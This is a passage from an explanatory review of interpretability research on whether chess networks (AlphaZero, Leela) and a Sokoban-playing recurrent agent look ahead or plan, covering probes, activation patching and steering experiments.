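Ruoss and colleagues argue that memorization can't explain their results, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in their puzzles appeared in that data. This rules out a lookup table of whole boards but not recognition, which can work on parts of a board. Chase and Simon's master could rebuild an unfamiliar position because it contained familiar groups of pieces. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. That fairly describes the network's output but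 doesn't explain how the network computes it.

The network's mistakes are ambiguous too. Its switching between different ways to win could reflect the lack of a plan, or it could reflect the training data, which gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100%, whether it took three moves or five. Even a network that searched perfectly would have had no reason to prefer the quicker one.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. Puzzle accuracy was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. If a network used extra layers to look further ahead, you might expect 32 to beat 16. However, a deeper network with the same number of parameters must be narrower, which could cancel the benefit.

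Positions with a forced checkmate give a more direct measure because the length of the solution is known. Miłosz and colleagues tested the 2,374-rated network on mates of one to five moves, counting only the player's own moves, and required every move in the line to be right. Longer mates give the network more chances to make a mistake, so the second row below divides each result by the result for mates one move shorter. This roughly estimates the network's accuracy on the first move alone, assuming the rest of the line is as hard as an average mate one move shorter.

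| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole line correct | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| First move correct (rough estimate) | 99.9% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 83.3% | 75.2% |

Accuracy falls with distance even after this correction. A shallow internal search would produce this decline, but so would recognition if long mates resemble the training positions less than short ones do. To tell the two explanations apart, a test has to separate the effect of depth from the effect of familiarity, as it does with human players.

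In another experiment, they trained a copy of the network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating in full games fell by about 258 points. A network can therefore get better at positions that seem to require calculation while becoming a much weaker player overall.

### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

Evidence from inside a network can show more than ratings can. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which had never trained on human games. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation combines hand-written scores for features such as material, mobility and king safety. The value of the king safety concept, for example, is the difference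 between Stockfish's king safety scores for White and Black. McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

At each of the 20 layers they studied, the network's activations for a position form a list z of 16,384 numbers. The probe predicts the concept's value as w · z + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. McGrath and colleagues fitted it on 100,000 positions from human games by choosing w and b to minimize

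average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

Here c is the true value of the concept, such as Stockfish's score for king safety, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second, scaled by λ, penalizes nonzero weights, so most weights end up at zero. The resulting sparse probe uses only a small part of the layer and is less able to compute the concept itself.

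They then measured accuracy on new positions with

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average value)

An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for every concept, at every layer and at many points during a million training steps. For comparison, they fitted probes that took the raw board as input, and probes that predicted random numbers instead of a concept.

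Many concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 training steps. Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation did very badly at first, improved substantially after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000. By 64,000 steps, their r² was above 0.75 after ten layers. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts never became readable, especially ones about pawns, although this may be because sparse probes are bad at picking up information spread over many squares.

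In a separate analysis, McGrath and colleagues used concept scores to predict AlphaZero's value estimate. Material became important first, at about 16,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important from 32,000. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He thought that the 32,000-step version was mainly better at judging material than the 16,000-step version, and that the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. His assessment suggests that what the probes detected also affected how the program played.

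Recent networks seem to contain a store of patterns very much like the one Chase and Simon proposed for human masters. Monroe and colleagues examined a relative of their 2,374-rated network that predicts human moves, using a tool that breaks its computation into thousands of simpler features. Many of these features respond to forks or pins and are most active on the squares involved.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

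A researcher can fit a probe of this kind only for a concept that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not have. They used its search to find them. For a given position, they compared the line that the search preferred with a line that it rejected, and assumed that some concept explained the preference. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfies

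minimize ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the two lines

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations for the positions reached in the preferred and rejected lines. In other words, the concept must be at least as present in the preferred line all the way along. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues included several rejected lines that branch off at different moves, which makes it less likely that the direction reflects a coincidence.

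To focus on advanced knowledge, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. To test whether each concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of the network that rarely chose AlphaZero's move in the relevant positions, trained it on some examples and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

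They also checked their method by steering the network. They used positions grouped by known strategic themes to find a direction for each theme, then pushed the network's activations along it. The network then solved more puzzles on that theme, so these directions can influence which move it picks.

Finally, four grandmasters, all rated above 2,600, tried to learn the new concepts. Each attempted 12 or 16 puzzles covering three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then attempted the same number of new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

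| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to its best square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, then retreated it to the same square. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept in the first test and two of four in the second.

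Together, the four players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. That is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. Schut and colleagues compared each player only with their own earlier score on different puzzles, and they acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. Some of the gain could come from easier puzzles or from practice with the format.

### Whether stored concepts rule out search

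The concept studies show that AlphaZero's network contains a great deal of chess knowledge, but they don't show that it plays by recognition, because a network that searched would need the same knowledge to evaluate the positions at the end of each line. For example, McGrath and colleagues probed the network for Stockfish's king safety score, which Stockfish itself uses while searching millions of positions a second.

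McGrath and colleagues do not draw that conclusion about AlphaZero either. They warn that their probes show only correlation, and they suspect that the network looks ahead at least one move, because accuracy in detecting whether the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move rose throughout the network. They suggest that training might produce look-ahead because AlphaZero's search sometimes stops halfway through an exchange of pieces and then depends on the network to judge a position where the next move matters a lot.

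This result is also ambiguous, because experienced players often recognise a threatened checkmate from the arrangement of the pieces, without imagining the move, and a network might do the same.

The concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from sequences of future moves aren't clear evidence of search inside the network. The hand-written search produced those sequences, and the network processed each position in a separate forward pass, so the method can't show whether the network represents any later positions when it sees only the first. The grandmasters' results can't show that the concepts work by recognition either, because the players studied AlphaZero's calculated lines and could calculate for themselves during the test.

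Recognition remains the simpler explanation for most of these findings, but none of them tests it against the alternative. A better test would check whether a network represents its own future moves and whether its current choice depends on them. If the network plays purely by recognition, its choice should not depend on them, and its play should get much worse when familiar patterns become unreliable, as they might in composed chess problems or in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

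## The view that chess networks look ahead

Jenner and colleagues tested directly whether a chess network's choice of move depends on moves it would make later. They ran the policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela) without the engine's hand-written search and looked for internal representations of future moves. They concluded that look-ahead plays an important part in many tactical positions. They don't claim this for every position, since even people can judge many positions without calculating.

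In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn from h7, which opens the column the black king stands on. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Each side's turn counts as one move, so the rook move is the third. The knight move loses a piece for nothing unless the rook move follows. If the network looks ahead, its preference for g6 should therefore depend on information about h4.

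### How Leela handles the board

Leela's policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Like Monroe and colleagues' network, it treats each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model treats each token of a text. Each square has its own 768 activations at every layer, so researchers can edit the activations for h4 without editing those for the other 63 squares.

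Squares exchange information through attention heads. In each head, each square assigns a weight to every square on the board and takes in information from each in proportion to its weight. That makes 4,096 weights (64 × 64) per head, and Leela has 24 heads in each layer.

At the end, the network scores each possible move using the activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). Information about a rook on h4 can therefore raise the score of the knight move to g6 only if it reaches g6 or the knight's starting square. This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that Leela also stores information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

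The network learned by imitating searches that an earlier Leela model had run. A Lichess bot that uses a slightly smaller version without search has reached ratings above 2,600 in fast games. Leela normally receives the last eight positions as input, but Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to need only the current one. This let them alter a board without inventing a matching history, and the network played just as well as before.

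### Using a weaker network to choose the positions

Jenner and colleagues first tried ordinary tactical puzzles, but the results were noisy and often small. They suspected that pattern matching was enough to solve many of the puzzles. The results became much cleaner once they removed every puzzle that a far weaker network could also solve.

The weaker network has only 390,000 parameters. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those where this network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of 10% or less, while Leela gave each of them at least 50%. They also required the weaker network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one obvious line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) passed.

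They used the weaker network again to choose the second board for activation patching. If that board is simply a different puzzle, almost everything in the network changes and many parts look important. They therefore made small alterations to each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. This usually gave a few hundred candidates, which they filtered in several steps:

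- Leela's probability for the original best move had to fall below 10%.
- The weaker network's confidence in that move had to stay almost the same or rise.
- The position could not become much better for the player, because then the original move might lose out only to some new and even stronger one.
- Among the boards that remained, they chose the one that changed the weaker network's move probabilities least.

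In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6. An extra piece there ruins the knight move, but only because it would block the rook's check from h4 two moves later.

This procedure isolates whatever Leela extracts from a position that the weaker network doesn't. The difference could be look-ahead or a larger stock of patterns, since a network with 109 million parameters can store far more of them than one with 390,000. Selecting positions this way makes any look-ahead easier to find, but doesn't by itself show that Leela looks ahead.

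### Disturbing the square of a future move

Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activations for one square at one layer at a time with those from the altered board, and measured how far the log odds of the correct move fell. If the network assigns probability p to a move, the move's log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)).

Patching the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 cut the log odds by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the target square of the first move, which were both bound to matter. Those largest effects averaged 0.55. The table converts these figures into probabilities, along with a cut of 1.5, which they use as a yardstick in later experiments.

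| Cut in log odds | Odds divided by | A 50% move falls to | An 80% move falls to | A 90% move falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (largest effect among other squares) | 1.7 | 37% | 70% | 84% |
| 1.5 (yardstick) | 4.5 | 18% | 47% | 67% |
| 1.88 (third move's target square) | 6.6 | 13% | 38% | 58% |

The comparison is demanding because, in each puzzle, it sets the third move's square against the most sensitive of 61 other squares. If h4 mattered only because busy squares near the king tend to matter, some other square should often have mattered as much.

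The square where patching has the most effect also changes from layer to layer. In the knight puzzle, it is h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. The averages over all the puzzles follow the same order. You would expect this order if the network first detects the altered piece, then computes how it affects the rook move, and finally adjusts the score of the knight move.

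The squares of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, which is harder to explain because a player who calculates has to consider that reply. Jenner and colleagues tentatively suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's move look any worse.

The effect also varies between puzzles. In *38.3*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Jenner told Filan (2024) that it tends to be large where it occurs but is absent in some puzzles. Jenner guesses that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but that rules of thumb are sometimes enough to settle the move. That is plausible, but the experiments can't distinguish it from a network that looks ahead only in certain kinds of position.

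### How the information reaches the first move

If h4 holds information that the network needs to score the knight move, some part of the network has to move that information to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched one attention head at a time and found that L12H12, the twelfth head in the twelfth layer, had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that moves information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

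They then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this cut the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The timing also fits the patching results, in which the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square dominates after layer 12.

Such a large effect is remarkable for one number out of about 1.5 million attention weights. In most of the puzzles, though, the cut was smaller than 1.5, so if future moves affect the choice in those puzzles at all, they can't do so only through L12H12.

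A player who looks ahead also has to work out what a future move would achieve. Many of Leela's attention heads follow the moves of a particular piece. In a "rook head", for example, each square attends mainly to squares a rook could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece would attack after moving.

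To test this, they blocked information from leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads that matched the piece making that move. They used only puzzles whose solutions go beyond the third move, so that there were further consequences to work out. This excluded the knight puzzle, but the same intervention there would cut h4 off from every square except d4 in every rook head. The link to d4 would remain so that the network could still represent the rook's move, but not what the rook would do once it arrived.

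This cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or a random square had little effect. The 60% isn't directly comparable to the 10% for L12H12, because this experiment removes many weights across two dozen or more heads, while the other removes one. The comparison with other pieces is more informative, because if the third move's square mattered only for some general reason, such as being close to the king, it should matter less which piece's heads the researchers blocked.

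### Reading the future move from the activations

The patching results show that the third move's square matters, but not that it holds information about the move itself. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to find that square from the activations. It is modelled on the way L12H12 calculates its weights:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of [(U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c]

Here t₁ is the target square of the first move, which the researchers can read from Leela's output, and t₃ is the target square of the third. The letter y stands for any square that might be t₃, and h is a square's list of 768 activations. The learned matrices U and V each compress such a list to 32 numbers. Multiplying the two short lists item by item and adding the results gives y a score, and c is a learned constant. Softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. In the knight puzzle, the probe compares every square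 with g6 and should give h4 the highest score. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each square's activations when the other's are held fixed. A second probe of the same form then predicts the square the piece comes from.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probe on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. It predicted the third move's target square correctly 92% of the time using activations from layer 12. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe isn't simply solving the puzzles itself.

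The untrained copy is a fairly weak comparison, though. A trained network contains a lot of useful chess information, such as which squares are under attack, and a probe might combine this into a good guess about the third move even if the network never does so. The puzzles also make the probe's task easier, because each has a single clear line that Leela would play correctly at every step.

Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. Removing the direction the probe had found often damaged Leela's play, but random changes to the activations did similar damage. The team also had no results showing that adding a direction from the probe changed Leela's choice of move. So the only evidence that the network uses the information the probe reads is that the probe and the patching experiments point to the same squares.

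### Where the evidence is weaker

In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, as they do when the pawn captures the knight on g6, compared with 47% of the original Lichess puzzles. The weaker network seems to have particular trouble with sacrifices, so removing the puzzles it could solve left mostly puzzles that involve them.

The effects are generally much weaker in puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, the single weight in L12H12 has less effect than the head's other 4,095 weights together, which reverses the main result. Jenner and colleagues suggest that some of the components they found may specialise in sacrifices. If so, part of the mechanism they found serves one family of tactics, and it's uncertain how much that part contributes to Leela's play in general.

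They also acknowledge that they can't explain precisely how the look-ahead works, that they studied unusually complex positions, and that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do. They examined only one line of play in each puzzle. Jenner told Filan that two procedures would fit the results. The network might start from an attractive checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it might go through its possible moves and check what each one leads to.

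Later work has removed some of these doubts. The earlier analysis used only puzzles that Leela solves, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) extends it to cases where learned preferences override the look-ahead. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the same knight puzzle in a newer Leela network. They broke the network's computation into many simpler features and measured how each one affected the chosen move and later features. A group of features for a rook attack was active on h4, and other features carried this information back to g6. This is only one example, but it supports the same conclusion with a different network and method.

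### Looking further ahead

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) asked how far ahead the same Leela network looks and whether it follows more than one line. Cruz reused the 22,500 puzzles and added about 2,200 whose solutions last exactly seven moves, four by the player and three by the opponent. Because such long puzzles are rare, Cruz accepted those in which the weaker network gave the first move a probability of up to 20%.

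Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Each new target square gets the next number. The knight puzzle is 112 because its first two moves land on g6 (square 1) and its third lands on h4 (square 2). Patching the square of the player's latest move had very different effects depending on how the last three moves related to each other.

| Last three moves | Three-move puzzle | Five-move puzzle | Effect of patching the final square |
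|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | Strong |
| All three moves land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 122 | 11233 | Weak |

The attention heads showed a similar dependence. Patching L12H12 cut the log odds by 0.73 on average in puzzles of type 112, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. In puzzles of types 122 and 123, patching had no strong effect for any head.

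For longer lines, Cruz found that the fifth move's square affects Leela's first move in most types of puzzle. The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Patching its square had a small effect, and a probe identified the square only slightly better than it did from an untrained network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of what Leela can take into account. Leela seems to look about five moves ahead in suitable positions, with a little information about the seventh.

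The probes also predicted the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect. The network evidently contains this information, which makes it less puzzling that Jenner and colleagues found no trace of the opponent's reply. Cruz did not find out how Leela uses the information.

The network seems to reuse the same mechanism at different points in a line of moves, which is the most interesting result for the look-ahead view. L12H12 carries information from the third move's square to the first in some puzzles, from the fifth to the first in others, and in 11223 puzzles from the fifth to the third as well. It responds to the relation between neighbouring moves, whether they come early or late in the line. A network that had learned a separate rule for each tactic would be less likely to work this way. However, Cruz reports that 12334 puzzles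 don't fit the pattern.

L12H12 is also more important when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, is more important when it doesn't. This specialisation fits less well with a general look-ahead procedure, because a hand-written search treats a mating line like any other and gives it a better score at the end. Leela's look-ahead may be closer to a set of learned routines for common kinds of tactic, each of which can operate at several distances.

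### Whether Leela compares several lines

A network that looked five moves along a single line would be looking ahead but not searching. In a post on work with colleagues, Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but notes that it wouldn't have to. It could examine one promising line and, if that turned out badly, fall back on a move that generally looks safe.

Jenner told Filan that the team had tried one informal test, using a few positions where either of two first moves would lead to checkmate. Leela's value estimate stayed high when they interfered with one of the moves, but when they interfered with both, it fell by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This suggests that the network had represented both routes to checkmate and that either was enough to keep the estimate high. But the team never found a way to run the test on many puzzles and did not publish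 it.

Cruz built a larger test from puzzles where Leela assigns each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, Leela had to assign a probability of at least 70% to one reply by the opponent, and then to one next move by the player. The player's moves in the two lines had to land on four different squares, and neither line could be a quick checkmate. Of just over four million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions. The published patching results cover four types of puzzle, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 examples.

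Patching the first square of line B consistently made Leela more likely to play A, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, because a move's score depends directly on its target square. More importantly, patching the square of B's *third* move often had the same effect, so information about a later move in one line affects the choice between the two lines. The effects were smaller than in the single-line experiments and varied between types of puzzle. Cruz notes that Leela's probability is already split between the two moves, which leaves less room for change.

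This result goes beyond Jenner and colleagues' experiments because it suggests that Leela represents continuations of two different moves in the same forward pass. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers B's probability raises A's. Two look-ahead processes, each supporting its own first move, would give the same result without either influencing the other. Cruz found that L12H12 does treat the two lines independently in these puzzles.

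Work by Lin and colleagues also suggests that the network computes the lines in parallel. They took the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's two top-scoring moves, and measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. The overlap averaged 7.05%, and 1.63% where one move scored much higher. Features that supported one move also affected each other much more than they affected features that supported the other. Some of this separation is expected because the network scores each move from a different pair of squares. The measurements concern candidate first moves, whether or not the network has looked beyond them.

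The evidence supports the first part of the definition of search, that the network generates more than one line, but only in a few hundred positions chosen because two moves looked about equally good. An engine also spends much of its computation on lines it examines and rejects. Nobody has shown that Leela does this, or that it evaluates the position at the end of each line and carries that value back to the first move. One could test the latter by altering a detail so that only the final position of one line becomes worse, and checking whether Leela's preference shifts towards the other line by a matching amount.

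Cruz also made some puzzles by hand in which two different first moves each led to checkmate on the third move, which never happens in the Lichess collection. A three-move search would find both mates, but Leela sometimes played neither, even in fairly simple positions. In one such puzzle, L12H12 still attended weakly to the squares of both mating lines. Cruz suggests that positions like these may never have appeared in Leela's training. If Leela's look-ahead depends that much on familiar situations, it could consist of stored patterns several moves long. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

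## Planning inside a Sokoban-playing network

The most detailed account of how a network builds a plan is of one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. This network has about 1.3 million parameters, compared with Leela's 109 million. It keeps a memory from one move to the next, so researchers can follow a plan as it changes.

### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of walls and floor and has to push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square, and the player can't pull it back, so some pushes are irreversible. A box in a corner can never leave, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box in the mouth of a corridor may cut the player off from everything behind it. The game continues after such a mistake, but the player can no longer solve the level. Sometimes the push that causes this is also the most tempting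 one, because it immediately puts a box on a target.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, the agent that most of this research examines. It plays computer-generated levels with four boxes and an 8-by-8 playing area. A ConvLSTM is a network layer whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer's memory consists of 32 board-sized grids called channels, and each channel stores one number per square. The layer updates each square by combining the values in the 3-by-3 patch around it, using small grids of learned weights called kernels. It uses the same kernels everywhere on the board.

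The standard version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. If s is the network's memory, i is the encoded board and f is one run through the layers, the memory after move t is

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

This gives the network nine layers of computation per move. The network also starts each move with the memory left from the previous one, so an unfinished plan can carry over. Leela, in contrast, starts afresh with every position.

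The agent learned by playing levels and adjusting its weights to earn more reward. The training was model-free, meaning the agent was given no model of the game to calculate with. Unlike Leela, it also had no search to imitate. It earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. If this agent plans, it must have developed the ability from training on reward alone.

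### Gains from thinking time

Guez and colleagues looked for planning in the agent's behaviour. They expected a planner to solve new levels, learn from few examples and improve with more computing time. The DRC solved 99% of new levels of the easiest type, compared with 96% for a large network without a memory and 84% for a network with a built-in method for simulating possible futures. After training on only 10,000 levels, the DRC did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while a smaller version with one layer and one tick did 33.5 points worse. When the levels had seven boxes instead of four, the DRC's performance fell by 3.5%.

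These results, like high ratings in chess, could come from a large and flexible store of patterns. The test of thinking time is more informative. Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that the network kept running on an unchanged board. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, so the network's computation must normally be unfinished when it makes its first move. The test can't show what the network is computing, though, and part of the benefit might come from giving information time to spread across the board.

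In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the DRC and studied why extra time helps it. Six extra steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, the agent otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. Success dropped slightly beyond 16 extra steps.

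The researchers also found that the agent often walks in a small loop, returning to the same square without touching a box. This looks wasteful because each step carries a penalty. They recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, mostly starting within the first five steps, and ran several experiments to test whether the agent was using them as time to plan.

- When they made the agent stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early loops disappeared.
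- When they replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent took the same route for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- When they trained new agents that could stand still at a lower cost than moving, those agents stood still more often, while the total time spent looping or standing still stayed about the same.

Together, these results are good evidence that most of the loops provide useful computing time, although a few are probably accidental. Training would favour them because a four-step loop lost this agent only 0.4 points, far less than the 10 points it would lose by making the level unsolvable. It isn't clear that the network represents that it is pausing, because a probe trained to detect loops did only a little better than a constant guess. The network might loop simply because it doesn't strongly favour any push until its plan is more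 complete.

### Reading the plan from the network

Bush and colleagues checked the DRC against the three requirements in their definition of planning: forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them. To find out whether it forms plans, they trained probes to answer two questions about every square on the board:

- Will the agent step onto this square again, and if so, in which direction will it be moving the next time?
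- Will the agent push a box off this square, and if so, in which direction will the next push go?

The possible answers to each question are up, down, left, right and never. If you draw the directions as arrows on the board, they trace the routes the agent and boxes will take. The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so they aren't visible on the board.

Each probe was simple and used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square. Bush and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. They averaged it over the five answers, because "never" is correct for most squares and would otherwise dominate the score. In the second layer, the average was about 0.86 for the agent's steps and 0.93 for the box pushes. The same probes scored only 0.23 and 0.25 on the raw board.

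That comparison is a little unfair, since one square of the raw board contains no information about its surroundings. With a 3-by-3 patch of squares, the probe for box pushes still scored much higher on the network's second layer (0.95) than on the raw board (about 0.52). A similar probe in Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened, which suggests that an observer could use it to forecast the agent's actions.

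If the agent builds its plan step by step, the plan should improve while the agent stands still. Bush and colleagues held the agent in place for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks of computation. Over those ticks, the probes became more accurate at predicting both the agent's steps and the box pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues saw a similar improvement when the agent paused on its own by moving in loops. On hard levels, its plans had an F1 of 51% when a loop began, compared with 68% at similar moments outside loops. They then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside loops.

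Another experiment links thinking time to distance. Bush and colleagues designed levels in which the agent starts beside a box that it can immediately push onto a target at the entrance to a corridor. Doing so blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable, because another box and target are at the far end. The researchers made versions of each level with corridors of different lengths.

| Length of corridor (squares) | Extra thinking steps needed to solve at least half of the levels |
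|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

The probes suggest why longer corridors take more time. The planned route grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and once it reaches the entrance, the agent plans to push the nearby box out of the way instead. This is harder to explain by recognition than the chess results were. Even if long corridors are less familiar to the network, that alone wouldn't explain why a few more ticks on the same board solve the problem, or why the number of ticks needed rises so steadily with distance.

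The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less systematic and consists mainly of examples from levels that the researchers designed. In some, the network plans a short route that can't work and then replaces it with a longer one. In others, it plans to push two boxes to the same target and then sends one of them elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way around it. It only sometimes changed its plan when they removed a wall to open a shortcut. Taufeeque and colleagues also found a level where the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. The network clearly corrects many bad plans, but not reliably.

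### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

Bush and colleagues used steering to test whether the plan affects what the agent does. They designed levels with a short route and a longer one. In half of the levels, the agent had to walk one of the routes, and in the other half it had to push a box along one. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers tried to make it take the long one by editing its memory. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the first square of the long route.

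They tested 200 levels of each kind and counted a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the longer route. For comparison, they also added random directions of a similar size.

| Layer they changed | Agent's route: probe's directions | Agent's route: random directions | Box's route: probe's directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
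| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, possibly because almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. But the probe's directions did much better, and in the third layer random directions almost never redirected a box. After steering, the probes also showed a new plan along the longer route, so the agent was probably following a changed plan and not just reacting to a disturbance.

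Bush and colleagues also tested the agent on 200 corridor levels that it never solved without extra time. Adding part of the correct plan to its memory, such as a step into the corridor, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. This is especially good evidence that the network uses the plan, because random damage would be unlikely to help it avoid a trap.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to steer single moves on standard hard levels instead of specially designed ones. Changing the box plan produced the intended push 49.3% of the time. Steering often failed when the push would have left a box stuck, so they also measured how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, and found that it did 82.5% of the time. When they stopped interfering after a few moves, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

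Changing the plan for the agent's own steps had much less effect in this study. It worked only 20.7% of the time by the more generous measure, compared with 98.8% for Bush and colleagues. The levels probably explain much of the difference. In their levels, the agent had to choose a path before it reached any boxes. On standard levels, the agent is often pushing a box, and the box plan then largely determines its steps.

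### Planning appears early in training

If extra thinking time helps the agent because the agent uses it to improve a plan, the ability to plan and the benefit from extra time should appear at about the same point in training. Bush and colleagues tested this by saving a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many extra medium levels it could solve after standing still for five steps. The probes' performance was strongly correlated with the number of extra levels solved, and the agent benefited reliably from extra time only after its plan representations had become fairly accurate.

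Many abilities improve early in training, so two could rise together without one causing the other. Bush and colleagues also measured how much each copy's plan improved while the agent stood still. The copies whose plans improved were also the ones that solved more levels with extra time. Their explanation accounts for this better than a general improvement in skill does, but it is still only a correlation. The steering experiments are stronger evidence that the agent depends on the plan.

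### How the network builds a route

A probe can show that a plan exists without explaining how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the method from the network's weights. Individual channels contain the plan, so it can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong value on a square means that the agent will push a box to the right from there. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are what the paper calls path channels: 20 represent box routes, 10 represent the agent's route and 29 combine several directions.

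One test level has a box above and to the left of its target. The agent can push the box down and then right, or right and then down. The two routes are equally good, and the network settles on one of them.

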